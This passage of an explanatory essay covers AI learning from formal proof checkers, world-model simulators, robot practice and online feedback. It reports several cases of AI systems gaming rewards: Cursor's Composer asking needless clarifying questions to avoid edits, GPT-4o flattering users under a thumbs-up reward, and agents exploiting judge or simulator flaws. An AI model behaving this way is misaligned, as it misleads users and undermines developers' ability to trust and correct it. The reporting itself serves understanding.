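Lean played a much larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), which would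 take a referee almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. One of the independent kernels checked the proof in under half an hour (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) a day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proves the expert-reviewed version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Several independently written kernels also accepted the proof.

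The checker let people trust the proof quickly, but finding it took a great deal of human work. According to Torres's summary of a report in *Quanta Magazine*, Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told the magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

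Some systems start with the formal proof. A system from the start-up Axiom translates a problem into Lean, proves it there and leaves people to write the explanation. Axios reports in *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) that the system has sometimes solved an open research problem on its own in about 24 hours. A timeline on the Lean website lists nine problems posed by Paul Erdős that DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved autonomously. General-purpose models have also become good at formal work, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how mathematicians can now use them to verify their own papers.

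Informal reasoning therefore probably produced most of the year's new arguments, and formal checking gave people good reason to trust some of them. Training with a proof checker may also have improved the models' informal reasoning, but the finished proofs can't show how much.

### When the formal statement is wrong

A proof checker can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard's Xena post includes an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In ordinary notation, the attempt reads: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

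A mistranslation that makes a theorem false would probably come to light, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous because the proof succeeds and the error can go unnoticed. In a standard test set, Hubert and colleagues found problems whose assumptions contradicted each other, which makes it possible to prove anything. Mistranslations that were harmless as practice material would matter a great deal to someone relying on the result.

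A formal statement is much easier to check when people have already agreed on the definitions. Mathlib contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed, but stating the Hodge conjecture formally needs more than 10,000 lines of new code. Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false.

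A formal proof can also fail to match the written proof it is meant to check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so checking it gave no assurance about the written argument. They also argue that guaranteeing a faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve that problem in general. Such a result rules out a perfect translator, but it does not establish how often a good one makes mistakes.

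### Which theorems are worth proving?

Lean accepts a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as it would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a model rewarded for every accepted proof could produce trivial theorems forever. Rewards for difficulty and novelty help prevent this, but a theorem can be difficult and new without interesting anyone. For instance, factoring a randomly chosen 300-digit number may take a great deal of computation, but mathematicians would learn nothing from the result. Hubert and colleagues note that AlphaProof works with a fixed library of concepts, whereas research mathematics keeps adding new ones. They say that giving AI a sense of which ideas are interesting or beautiful is an open research question.

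In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a related objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

The Riemann proof arrived two months later and illustrates their concern, because people know that the hypothesis is true but cannot yet follow the argument. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, is using several AI models to write a readable guide. Its second draft, published on the page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), ran to 265 pages within two days but still relies on thirteen intermediate claims that it does not prove. AI may end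 up explaining such proofs as well as finding them. But a proof checker does not reward good explanations, so developers would need another signal to train that skill.

A related worry is that companies will formalise existing mathematics too hastily. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) support the aim but warn that a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

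### Why software is harder to specify

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including AI development. Formal proof is the most favourable case, because mathematicians share precise definitions and can usually state a famous conjecture in a sentence or two. Most software is harder to judge. What it should do depends on what its users want, and they have rarely written all of that down.

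Even simple programs are easy to specify badly. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. In a system like that of Wilf and colleagues, a model writes the specifications. If it left out this second requirement, the checker would accept the empty-list program and the solver would learn from it.

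Some useful programs have short specifications. A compression program, for example, should let users recover exactly the file they started with. In February 2026, a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input. De Moura noted in the talk *Lean* (2026) that the AI had no special training in theorem proving.

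Most applications have no such rule. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging website built entirely in Lean. Its developer relied on ordinary test suites to define what the site should do and proved only a few of its properties. A proof could show that the site never displays a private draft to a stranger, but not that readers find the menus easy to use.

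Specifications for programs that control physical equipment also depend on assumptions about the world. A proof might show that a heating controller turns off the heat whenever its sensor reads 80 degrees, but the room could still overheat if the sensor is faulty. Lean can check what follows from a description of the sensor, but only measurements can show whether the description is accurate.

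## Can a simulator stand in for the real world?

A simulator is a program that predicts the results of an action. It lets an AI system practise many times without breaking anything or waiting for real events. This works when the simulator is accurate about whatever determines success. To make it accurate, developers need measurements or recordings of the real world, and many of the recordings they use today show people at work or play.

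### Hand-written and learned simulators

A physics engine is a simulator that programmers write by hand. It tracks the position, speed and mass of every object and uses the laws of mechanics to calculate where everything will be a fraction of a second later. It is reliable within the limits of its equations, but someone has to describe every object and decide how surfaces grip, bend and slide. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, notes that it takes a lot of labour to simulate the properties that determine a robot's success.

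A world model is a simulator that a neural network learns from recordings. The network receives the latest video frames and an action, such as pressing a key to move left, and learns to predict the next frame, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. Because the network learns this way, nobody has to program how a ball rolls. Google's *Ask a Techspert* describes generated worlds in which a user can bump into a ball and set it rolling, with no game engine running in the background.

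科技日报's *世界模型* (2026), an overview in a Chinese science newspaper, describes Fysiverse, which combines a physics engine that calculates what will happen with a generative model that draws it. Another system, H-JEPA, predicts a compressed description of the scene, so it doesn't have to get every pixel right. It raised the success rate of planning in a simulated maze from 18 to 73 per cent.

### How Dreamer 4 learned without playing

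*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the real game during training. A player has to gather wood, make tools, and dig for stone and iron before reaching a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

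Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors. The recordings include every key press and mouse movement, along with labels for events such as obtaining an item. Training had three stages:

1. The world model learned to predict each frame from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The same network learned to imitate the players and to predict when an action would complete a task and earn a reward.
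3. The agent practised inside the world model. Each practice run began at a recorded moment. The agent chose an action, the model predicted the next frame, and the agent chose again. Reinforcement learning then favoured actions that led to more predicted reward than expected.

A reward that arrives n actions later counts for 0.997ⁿ of its full value. At 1,000 actions, or 50 seconds of play, that is about 5 per cent. A diamond 24,000 actions away would count for almost nothing, so the agent needs nearer goals. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 20 shorter tasks. In the tests, they gave it a fixed sequence of those tasks that leads to a diamond, so people supplied the plan as well as the recordings.

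In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent, made an iron one in 29 per cent and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. A comparison agent, which started from a general vision-language model and only imitated the players, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Practice in the world model helped most with the later, harder steps.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier version, Dreamer 3, found diamonds without any human recordings but took up to 100 million steps in the real game. The table compares both versions with VPT, an OpenAI agent that learned mainly from web videos of people playing.

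| Agent | Recorded play by contractors, hours | Web video, hours | Practice in the real game, hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | Diamonds in every training run |
| VPT, imitation only | 2,500 | 270,000 | 0 | Occasional wooden pickaxes |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | 2,500 | 270,000 | 194,000 | Diamonds and diamond pickaxes |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | Diamonds in 0.7 per cent of games |

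Dreamer 3 also had an easier task, because it could craft items with a single command while the others had to use the mouse. Still, the comparison shows that human recordings and real practice can partly replace each other. Mistakes made while practicing in Minecraft do no physical damage, but a half-trained robot in a kitchen could do a lot in 1,400 hours, which makes learning from recordings attractive there.

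World models may not need many recordings that include actions. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on all their video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 hours. On one measure of image accuracy, the model got 85 per cent of the benefit of having all the actions, and on another it got the full benefit. Developers could therefore use ordinary web video, which has no record of key presses. Most of that video is still human data in a broad sense, since people chose what to film and often appear in it.

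### Practising in generated worlds

Dreamer 4's world model covers one game. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a new world from a text description and let a user or an agent move around in it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that this version runs at 24 frames a second and stays largely consistent for a few minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. It supports few actions besides moving around, and it has trouble with several independent characters in one scene. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a successor in October with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human motion. Google opened it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan in November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

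Google DeepMind has used Genie 3 to train SIMA 2, an agent that plays video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes the training loop. Gemini looks at the current scene and sets a task that seems achievable. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and a second copy of Gemini watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts and tries again.

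The researchers first tested the scoring on a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played. SIMA 2 succeeded on less than a quarter of the tasks at first and on all of them by the end, with a higher average score than people who had played for several hours. Since the same judge scored both the training and the test, SIMA 2 may partly have learned what the judge scores highly. In a second, more convincing experiment, the agent trained on tasks that Gemini set. It then followed the researchers' instructions much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 could, and built a shelter within an hour.

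SIMA 2 practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes it had not practised in, such as walking to a red mushroom. Nearly all the tasks involved finding the way to something, which is the kind of action that Genie 3 simulates best.

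The loop needs no new human demonstrations, but it depends on a lot of earlier human work. Recordings of human players make up most of SIMA 2's training data. Without that training, two Gemini models succeeded on only 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of tasks in the games used for training. Contractors also suggested most of the tasks for an earlier round of reinforcement learning, and the researchers adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences between pairs of attempts. Gemini learned what makes a sensible task from pretraining on human text and images.

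### Why skills fail outside the simulator

Small errors add up over a long simulation, because a world model predicts each frame from its own earlier predictions. Suppose each frame has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a mistake that matters, and the model never recovers from one. At 20 frames a second, the chance that the simulation is still accurate is 83 per cent after 9.6 seconds, 30 per cent after a minute and close to zero after 20 minutes.

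Dreamer 4's model keeps only the last 9.6 seconds in memory, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. A person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a small wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. After the player placed a few blocks, the earlier model tended to add large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4 limits the effect of its model's errors by starting each practice run from a recorded moment. It also learns to estimate rewards that would come after the run ends, so it doesn't have to simulate the whole search for a diamond.

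The second problem is that training selects for the simulator's mistakes. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that would each succeed half the time in reality, and the simulator's estimates are off by random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The plan that looks best will have an estimated success rate of about 75 per cent. With 1,000 plans, that estimate rises to about 82 per cent. Searching more plans therefore raises the best simulated result without improving the real one.

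Systematic errors are worse, since an agent can learn to rely on them. Robot recordings mostly show successful demonstrations. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 explains in *机器人运动会散场后，自变量给机器人建了一座虚拟训练场* (2026) that from such recordings, a world model can learn that an object always rises when the gripper closes. A robot trained in this model could learn to close its gripper without aiming properly, and would then fail to pick up a real cup.

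Hafner and colleagues took two precautions against this kind of error. They trained the world model's predictions on a uniform sample of the recordings, leaving out the extra clips of successful play used to train the agent. They also penalised the agent for moving too far from the behaviour it had learned by imitation. The penalty keeps the agent in situations that the recordings cover, where the model is most reliable, but probably also makes it harder to discover a strategy that no human player used.

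Developers can also check the simulator against reality. The robotics company X Square Robot ran several robot control programs both in its world model, WALL-SS, and on real machines. 爱范儿 reports that programs that did well in simulation often did well in reality too. Such a simulator can save a lot of physical testing. But training a new program inside the simulator is much more likely to exploit the simulator's errors than using it to pick the best of a few finished programs.

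### Varying the simulation on purpose

Engineers can get a skill to transfer from an imperfect simulator to the real world by randomly changing the simulator's properties during training, a method called domain randomisation. A robot might practise with a slippery cup, then a heavy one, then under dim light with a slow camera. If it learns to cope with all of these, it may be able to handle the real world as another variation.

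For example, a gripper with two fingers can lift a cup of mass m only if each finger presses with a force of at least

F = mg / 2μ

where g is the strength of gravity and μ measures how well the fingers grip the surface. For a cup of 0.3 kilograms, a simulator that sets μ at 0.5 would teach the robot that 2.9 newtons is enough. If the real value is 0.35, the robot needs 4.2 newtons and drops the cup. If the simulator instead varies μ between 0.3 and 0.7, a robot that can't tell how slippery the cup is learns to press with 4.9 newtons, which also works on the real one.

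In 2018, OpenAI trained a program entirely in simulation to control a robot hand and turn a block in its palm. Friction, weight, lighting and other properties varied between attempts. The program then worked on the physical hand.

Randomisation can teach a robot to grip every cup hard enough to hold the slipperiest one, which may crush a paper cup. It also covers only the properties that someone thought to vary. If every simulated cup is rigid, varying the friction will not teach the robot that some cups bend.

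Robotics companies are now trying to extend simulation from walking to delicate handwork. The NVIDIA article *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes robots that practise aligning gears, connecting cables and assembling small parts in simulation. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) sets out a method for turning a real robot and its surroundings into a simulation, then creating many variations for training and testing. This reduces guesswork in choosing what to vary, but requires measuring each new setting.

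### Three doubts about simulation

The journalist Timothy Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data, and that people draw the wrong lessons from the success of chess computers. The rules of chess fit on a page and simulate the game perfectly. Dreamer 4 supports Lee's point, since its model took 2,541 hours of recordings to learn one game and still gets the inventory wrong. But a simulator's data doesn't have to come from people. Cameras, force sensors and robots can record how objects behave, so Lee's argument applies more to learning without real-world data than to learning without human data.

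Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, thinks simulation and videos of people can supplement data from real robots, but doubts that they can replace it. These substitutes help only where the same behaviour works both in the substitute setting and on a real robot. A more capable model is better at telling the two settings apart, so it can learn one behaviour for the simulator and another for the real robot, and less of what it learns in the simulator carries over. Developers could hide the differences from the model, but it would then lose information it needs to act well.

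One reader of Levine's essay replied that a tennis player can develop most of their skill in drills before facing strong opponents, so the useful question is how much real experience a robot needs. This seems right and compatible with Levine's view. Like self-grading, practice in a simulator can make an agent more skilled without adding information about the world. A modest amount of real data could then correct the simulator's errors.

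Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the essay on the era of experience, and his former student Khurram Javed raise the most sweeping doubt. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so every model of it is an approximation that the agent must keep updating as it meets new situations. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) develops a version in which the agent is a computation inside its environment. Such an agent can grow without ever becoming large enough to contain a full model of the world around it.

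The hypothesis is a strong argument against training an agent once in a fixed simulator and expecting it to cope with everything. It is a weaker argument against simulators that developers keep correcting. Sutton's own Dyna, a design from the early 1990s, learned from simulated experience while updating its model with real experience. A simulator can also leave out almost everything if it serves only one job, such as training a robot to climb stairs.

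### Where simulators are accurate enough

Software is the easiest thing to simulate, because a copy of a program behaves the same way as the original. An agent that practises on a copy of an accounting program works with the same menus and calculations it will find at work. Practice differs from the real job only where people are involved, such as when a customer sends a confusing request.

Physics engines work well for walking robots because the equations for rigid bodies are well known, and a robot can measure its balance many times a second and correct a small error before it grows. Docca notes that simulation has long been the proving ground for robots that walk, roll and hop. Handling cables or cloth is harder to simulate because the outcome depends on how the material bends, which varies from piece to piece.

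According to the encyclopaedia article *Genie (AI model)*, the self-driving car company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a simulator that produces matching camera and laser-scanner data, including for events its cars hardly ever meet. Practising for these events in simulation is much safer than waiting for them on the road. But these events also have the fewest recordings to check the simulator against, so success in simulating them is weaker evidence of how a car will perform on the road than success in simulated ordinary traffic.

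Simulators are least useful when nobody knows the rules yet and no recordings exist. A model of the liver can help researchers choose which new drug to test first, but if the drug works through an unknown mechanism, they will learn about that mechanism only from tests on cells, animals or patients.

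## How fast can AI systems learn from acting in the real world?

Acting in the real world gives an AI system feedback free of a simulator's errors, but the real world can't be sped up as a simulation can. The speed of learning varies greatly. A robot with some basic training can get much better at one task in a few hours of practice, and a widely used coding tool can learn from its users' reactions several times a day. Learning from laboratory experiments takes longer, and learning is slowest where a mistake could kill someone.

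### How a robot learns from its own attempts

Physical Intelligence controls its robots with a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso" and outputs arm movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes Recap, a method that lets such a model learn by practising. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, then from demonstrations of the specific task. The robot then attempts the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over the controls to correct a mistake.

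A single mark at the end of a long task doesn't show which movement made the difference. When a robot fails to fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine, the real mistake may have been gripping it at the wrong angle much earlier, as Physical Intelligence points out. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Recap deals with it by training a second network to predict, at any moment, how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. The value of a stretch of movement is then

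advantage = predicted steps left before − predicted steps left after − steps taken

Suppose the robot is predicted to need 400 more steps to finish, and 50 steps later the prediction is 300. The robot is 100 steps closer to finishing after only 50 steps, so the advantage is +50. If a bad grip instead raises the prediction to 500, the advantage is −150. The model trains on both good and bad attempts, with a label on each movement that shows whether its advantage was above a threshold. When the robot is deployed, the model always receives the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of movement that had that label in training.

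With practice, the robots finished more than twice as many espressos and varied items of laundry per hour, and failed about half as often. In T-shirt folding, two rounds of 300 attempts raised output by 50 per cent without human corrections. Assembling cardboard boxes was harder. Each round took 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them, and output fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

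### Faster practice and larger fleets

Several projects in 2026 reduced the time or the human help that practice requires. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the robot's movements during the hardest few seconds of a task. After 1 to 10 hours of human demonstrations per task, training took 400 to 1,000 attempts, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot movement. The robots did the hardest part of some tasks up to three times as fast.

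One of those tasks was plugging in an Ethernet cable. Half of the trained robot's insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The robot had learned to press the connector and wiggle it when the first push failed, which no demonstration showed. This small discovery supports the claim that practice can take a system beyond the examples people gave it. According to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the training took two hours but produced only 15 minutes of robot data, because resetting the scene and other overhead took up the rest.

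Other researchers pool the experience of many robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 16 robots that restocked groceries, brewed tea and mixed cocktails. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of up to 96 robots that learns without human corrections once practice begins. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of video from just before the end of the attempt and searches successful attempts for similar moments. The model then trains more often on what the successful robots did in those moments. In a test with 16 robots, leaving out this search lowered the success rate from 86.7 to 64.2 per cent.

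| Task | Practice | Result | Human work during practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds of 960 attempts | Twice as many boxes per hour | Verdicts, resets, corrections in 360 attempts per round |
| Driving a small screw | 400 to 1,000 attempts | Success on the hardest part rose from 20 to 65 per cent | Verdicts, resets, optional corrections, choosing when the small network took over |
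| Eight tasks, including tea and cocktails | Typically a few hours on 16 robots | 95 per cent average success | Some corrections |
| Packing a phone and accessories | 9,834 attempts on 96 robots | Success rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent | Verdicts, resets |

The phone-packing robots ended up with a much higher success rate than people controlling the same machines remotely, who succeeded 75 per cent of the time. But people had already supplied most of the skill. Across five tasks in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the average success rate was 36.3 per cent after the robots imitated demonstrations, 81.0 per cent after human corrections, and 97.3 per cent after the robots' own practice. Practice also needed a large fleet. With eight robots, phone packing was worse after practice than before.

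### How many attempts fit into a day?

A robot on a five-minute task can make at most 24 × 60 / 5 = 288 attempts a day, and a fleet of 100 can make 28,800. AlphaZero, which learned chess in simulation, played that many games about every 21 seconds. The fleet would need more than four years to make as many attempts as AlphaZero's 44 million games.

The phone-packing run provides a check on this estimate. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in just under seven hours of work, or about one every four minutes per robot. At that pace, 100 robots working around the clock would make roughly 36,000 attempts a day, but they would also need operators around the clock. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were making an attempt at any moment. Breakdowns took up 1.3 per cent of robot time, so most of the others were presumably waiting for someone to reset the table.

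The comparison with AlphaZero makes robots look slower than they are, because robots no longer start from random movements. If 1,000 attempts are enough to improve at a task, one robot needs three and a half days and a fleet of 100 needs 50 minutes. The time needed is a more serious limit for a robot meant to do almost anything. The fleet would take 347 days to practice 10,000 tasks 1,000 times each, unless practice on one task also improved others.

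Buying more robots doesn't make each attempt shorter. If the result of one attempt has to be known before anyone can plan the next, 100 robots are no faster than one. This limit matters much more for growing crops or testing medicines, where an attempt can take months or years, than for packing phones, where it takes seconds.

### Learning from what users accept

Software companies can collect feedback much faster, because their users produce it as they work. Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains Tab on these choices. In a simplified version, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects,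 and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance therefore gains 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15. The model maximises its average reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next update. The trained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Users therefore accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mostly learned to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected.

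The company later applied the idea to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved version every five hours. They train Composer with real customers because simulating a programmer is much harder than simulating a programmer's computer. In a comparison between versions, the improved version's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

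Gains this small are hard to detect without a huge number of users. Suppose 10 per cent of answers annoy the user and a new version lowers this to 9.7 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 155,000 answers from each version to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. A busy product can collect these quickly, but the fleet of 100 robots would need eleven days to make that many attempts.

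Frequent updates also let a model quickly learn to exploit flaws in its reward. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it was not penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, and the share of answers with edits fell until the company noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such flaws are easier to spot in a live product than in a simulation because customers complain, but this applies only to flaws that annoy customers.

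### Experiments that an AI system designs

Biology gives slower feedback than robots or software. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts it with mathematics, where a program can often check an idea immediately and at almost no cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. They aimed to make a protein more cheaply with cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. GPT-5 chose the ingredients for each mixture, and a program checked that the robots could carry out the plan. The robots combined the ingredients, left them for about 20 hours, and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 then analysed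 the results and designed the next round.

In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures, though OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives the figure as more than 36,000. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698. The 20-hour incubation would in principle allow about one round a day, so most of the six months was spent on things other than incubation.

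At first, the measurements were so noisy that four identical copies of a mixture could give results with a standard deviation of more than 40 per cent of their average. Ginkgo's staff changed some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, which cut the typical standard deviation to 17 per cent of the average. Even then, if one mixture is 10 per cent better than another and the laboratory tests four copies of each, the better one will look worse about one time in five.

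A precise measurement can also be of the wrong thing. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells the robots used for most tests, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid in the wells. People had to repeat the most promising experiments in tubes by hand.

They also helped in ways that make it hard to say how much GPT-5 learned from its experiments. After the third round, they improved the DNA and the cell extract. For the fourth, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, but the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. It covered a single protein, and OpenAI notes that the improvements may not carry over to others.

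At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a similar system for research on brewer's yeast identifies questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes, according to Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*. Google has tested agents that design molecules and run a liquid-handling robot. In one search, the agents appeared to have found a better molecule, until a control experiment showed that it didn't really recognise its target. The agents changed their design rules and did better in the next round, according to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*. Scientists still review the designs and supervise the robot.

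In most laboratories, which are not automated, AI may produce ideas faster than people can test them. Even at Ginkgo, designing a mixture took less time than testing it.

### Why self-driving cars took decades

Learning by trial and error requires exploration, or trying actions whose results are uncertain. In the robot experiments, a failed attempt usually required little more than a reset. Even so, Xu and colleagues penalised their small network for straying far from the large model's suggestions, and removing this penalty hurt performance more than any other change they tested. Like the similar penalty in Dreamer 4, it makes radically new methods harder to find.

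Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, use self-driving cars, whose mistakes on public roads can kill people, as a case study of how slow real-world learning can be. According to Transformer's summary of their argument, the cars developed along a similar path to AlphaZero, but over decades instead of hours, because safety and practical constraints limited the speed of each round of learning.

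It can take years just to find out whether a new version is safe. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles of driving. If a self-driving car were exactly that dangerous, the chance of no deaths in n million miles would be

e^(−0.012n)

which falls to 5 per cent at 250 million miles. A company would therefore need about that many miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars were safer than the average driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than eleven years, and a major software change would put the earlier evidence in doubt. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes, near misses and simulated traffic, but they then have to assume that these predict deaths.

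Driving is close to the worst case for learning by acting in the real world, because mistakes are rare and very harmful. A bad code suggestion wastes only a few seconds, so Cursor can safely try a new version on its customers the same afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore applies best to work such as surgery or running a power grid. It applies much less to AI research, most of which happens on computers. Whether the remaining delays would make AI development safer is a separate question.

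### Rewards that come from people

Real-world practice can replace many human demonstrations, but much of the feedback still comes from people. Silver and Sutton's long list of possible rewards includes likes, sales and visits, which all depend on how people react.

OpenAI discovered the risk of such signals in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed plainly bad ideas so much that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users who tried it seemed to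 like it, and OpenAI released it on the basis of the quantitative results.

A thumbs-up is a real consequence of the answer, but the user usually gives it before acting on the advice. It records whether the answer was pleasant to read, which poorly predicts whether a business plan will work. Cursor's check on whether an edit stays in the code is better because it depends on what the user later does with the edit.

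Silver and Sutton propose that users steer the choice of signals, which would help when users can tell that something is going wrong. But a person may be happy with bad health advice for years, and a developer who updates a model every few hours cannot wait that long to find out the advice was bad.

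## Which domains allow open-ended improvement?

Mathematics and programming come closest to letting AI systems improve indefinitely, because a program can check the results and there is always another problem to solve. AI research is similar wherever someone has defined a score. In most other fields, feedback is slow or comes from people who may not recognise work better than their own.

### What makes a system open-ended

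Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if its output stays both novel and learnable to an observer. The output could be a series of theorems, aircraft designs or game strategies. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting the item produced at time T, after studying everything up to time t. The output is novel if harder surprises always lie ahead:

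for every T > t, there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

It is learnable if studying more of the earlier output always helps:

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

Suppose a student has read the first ten theorems in a series. If the series is novel, some later theorem will surprise the student more than the eleventh would. If it is learnable, the fiftieth theorem will be less surprising to a student who has read forty than to one who has read ten.

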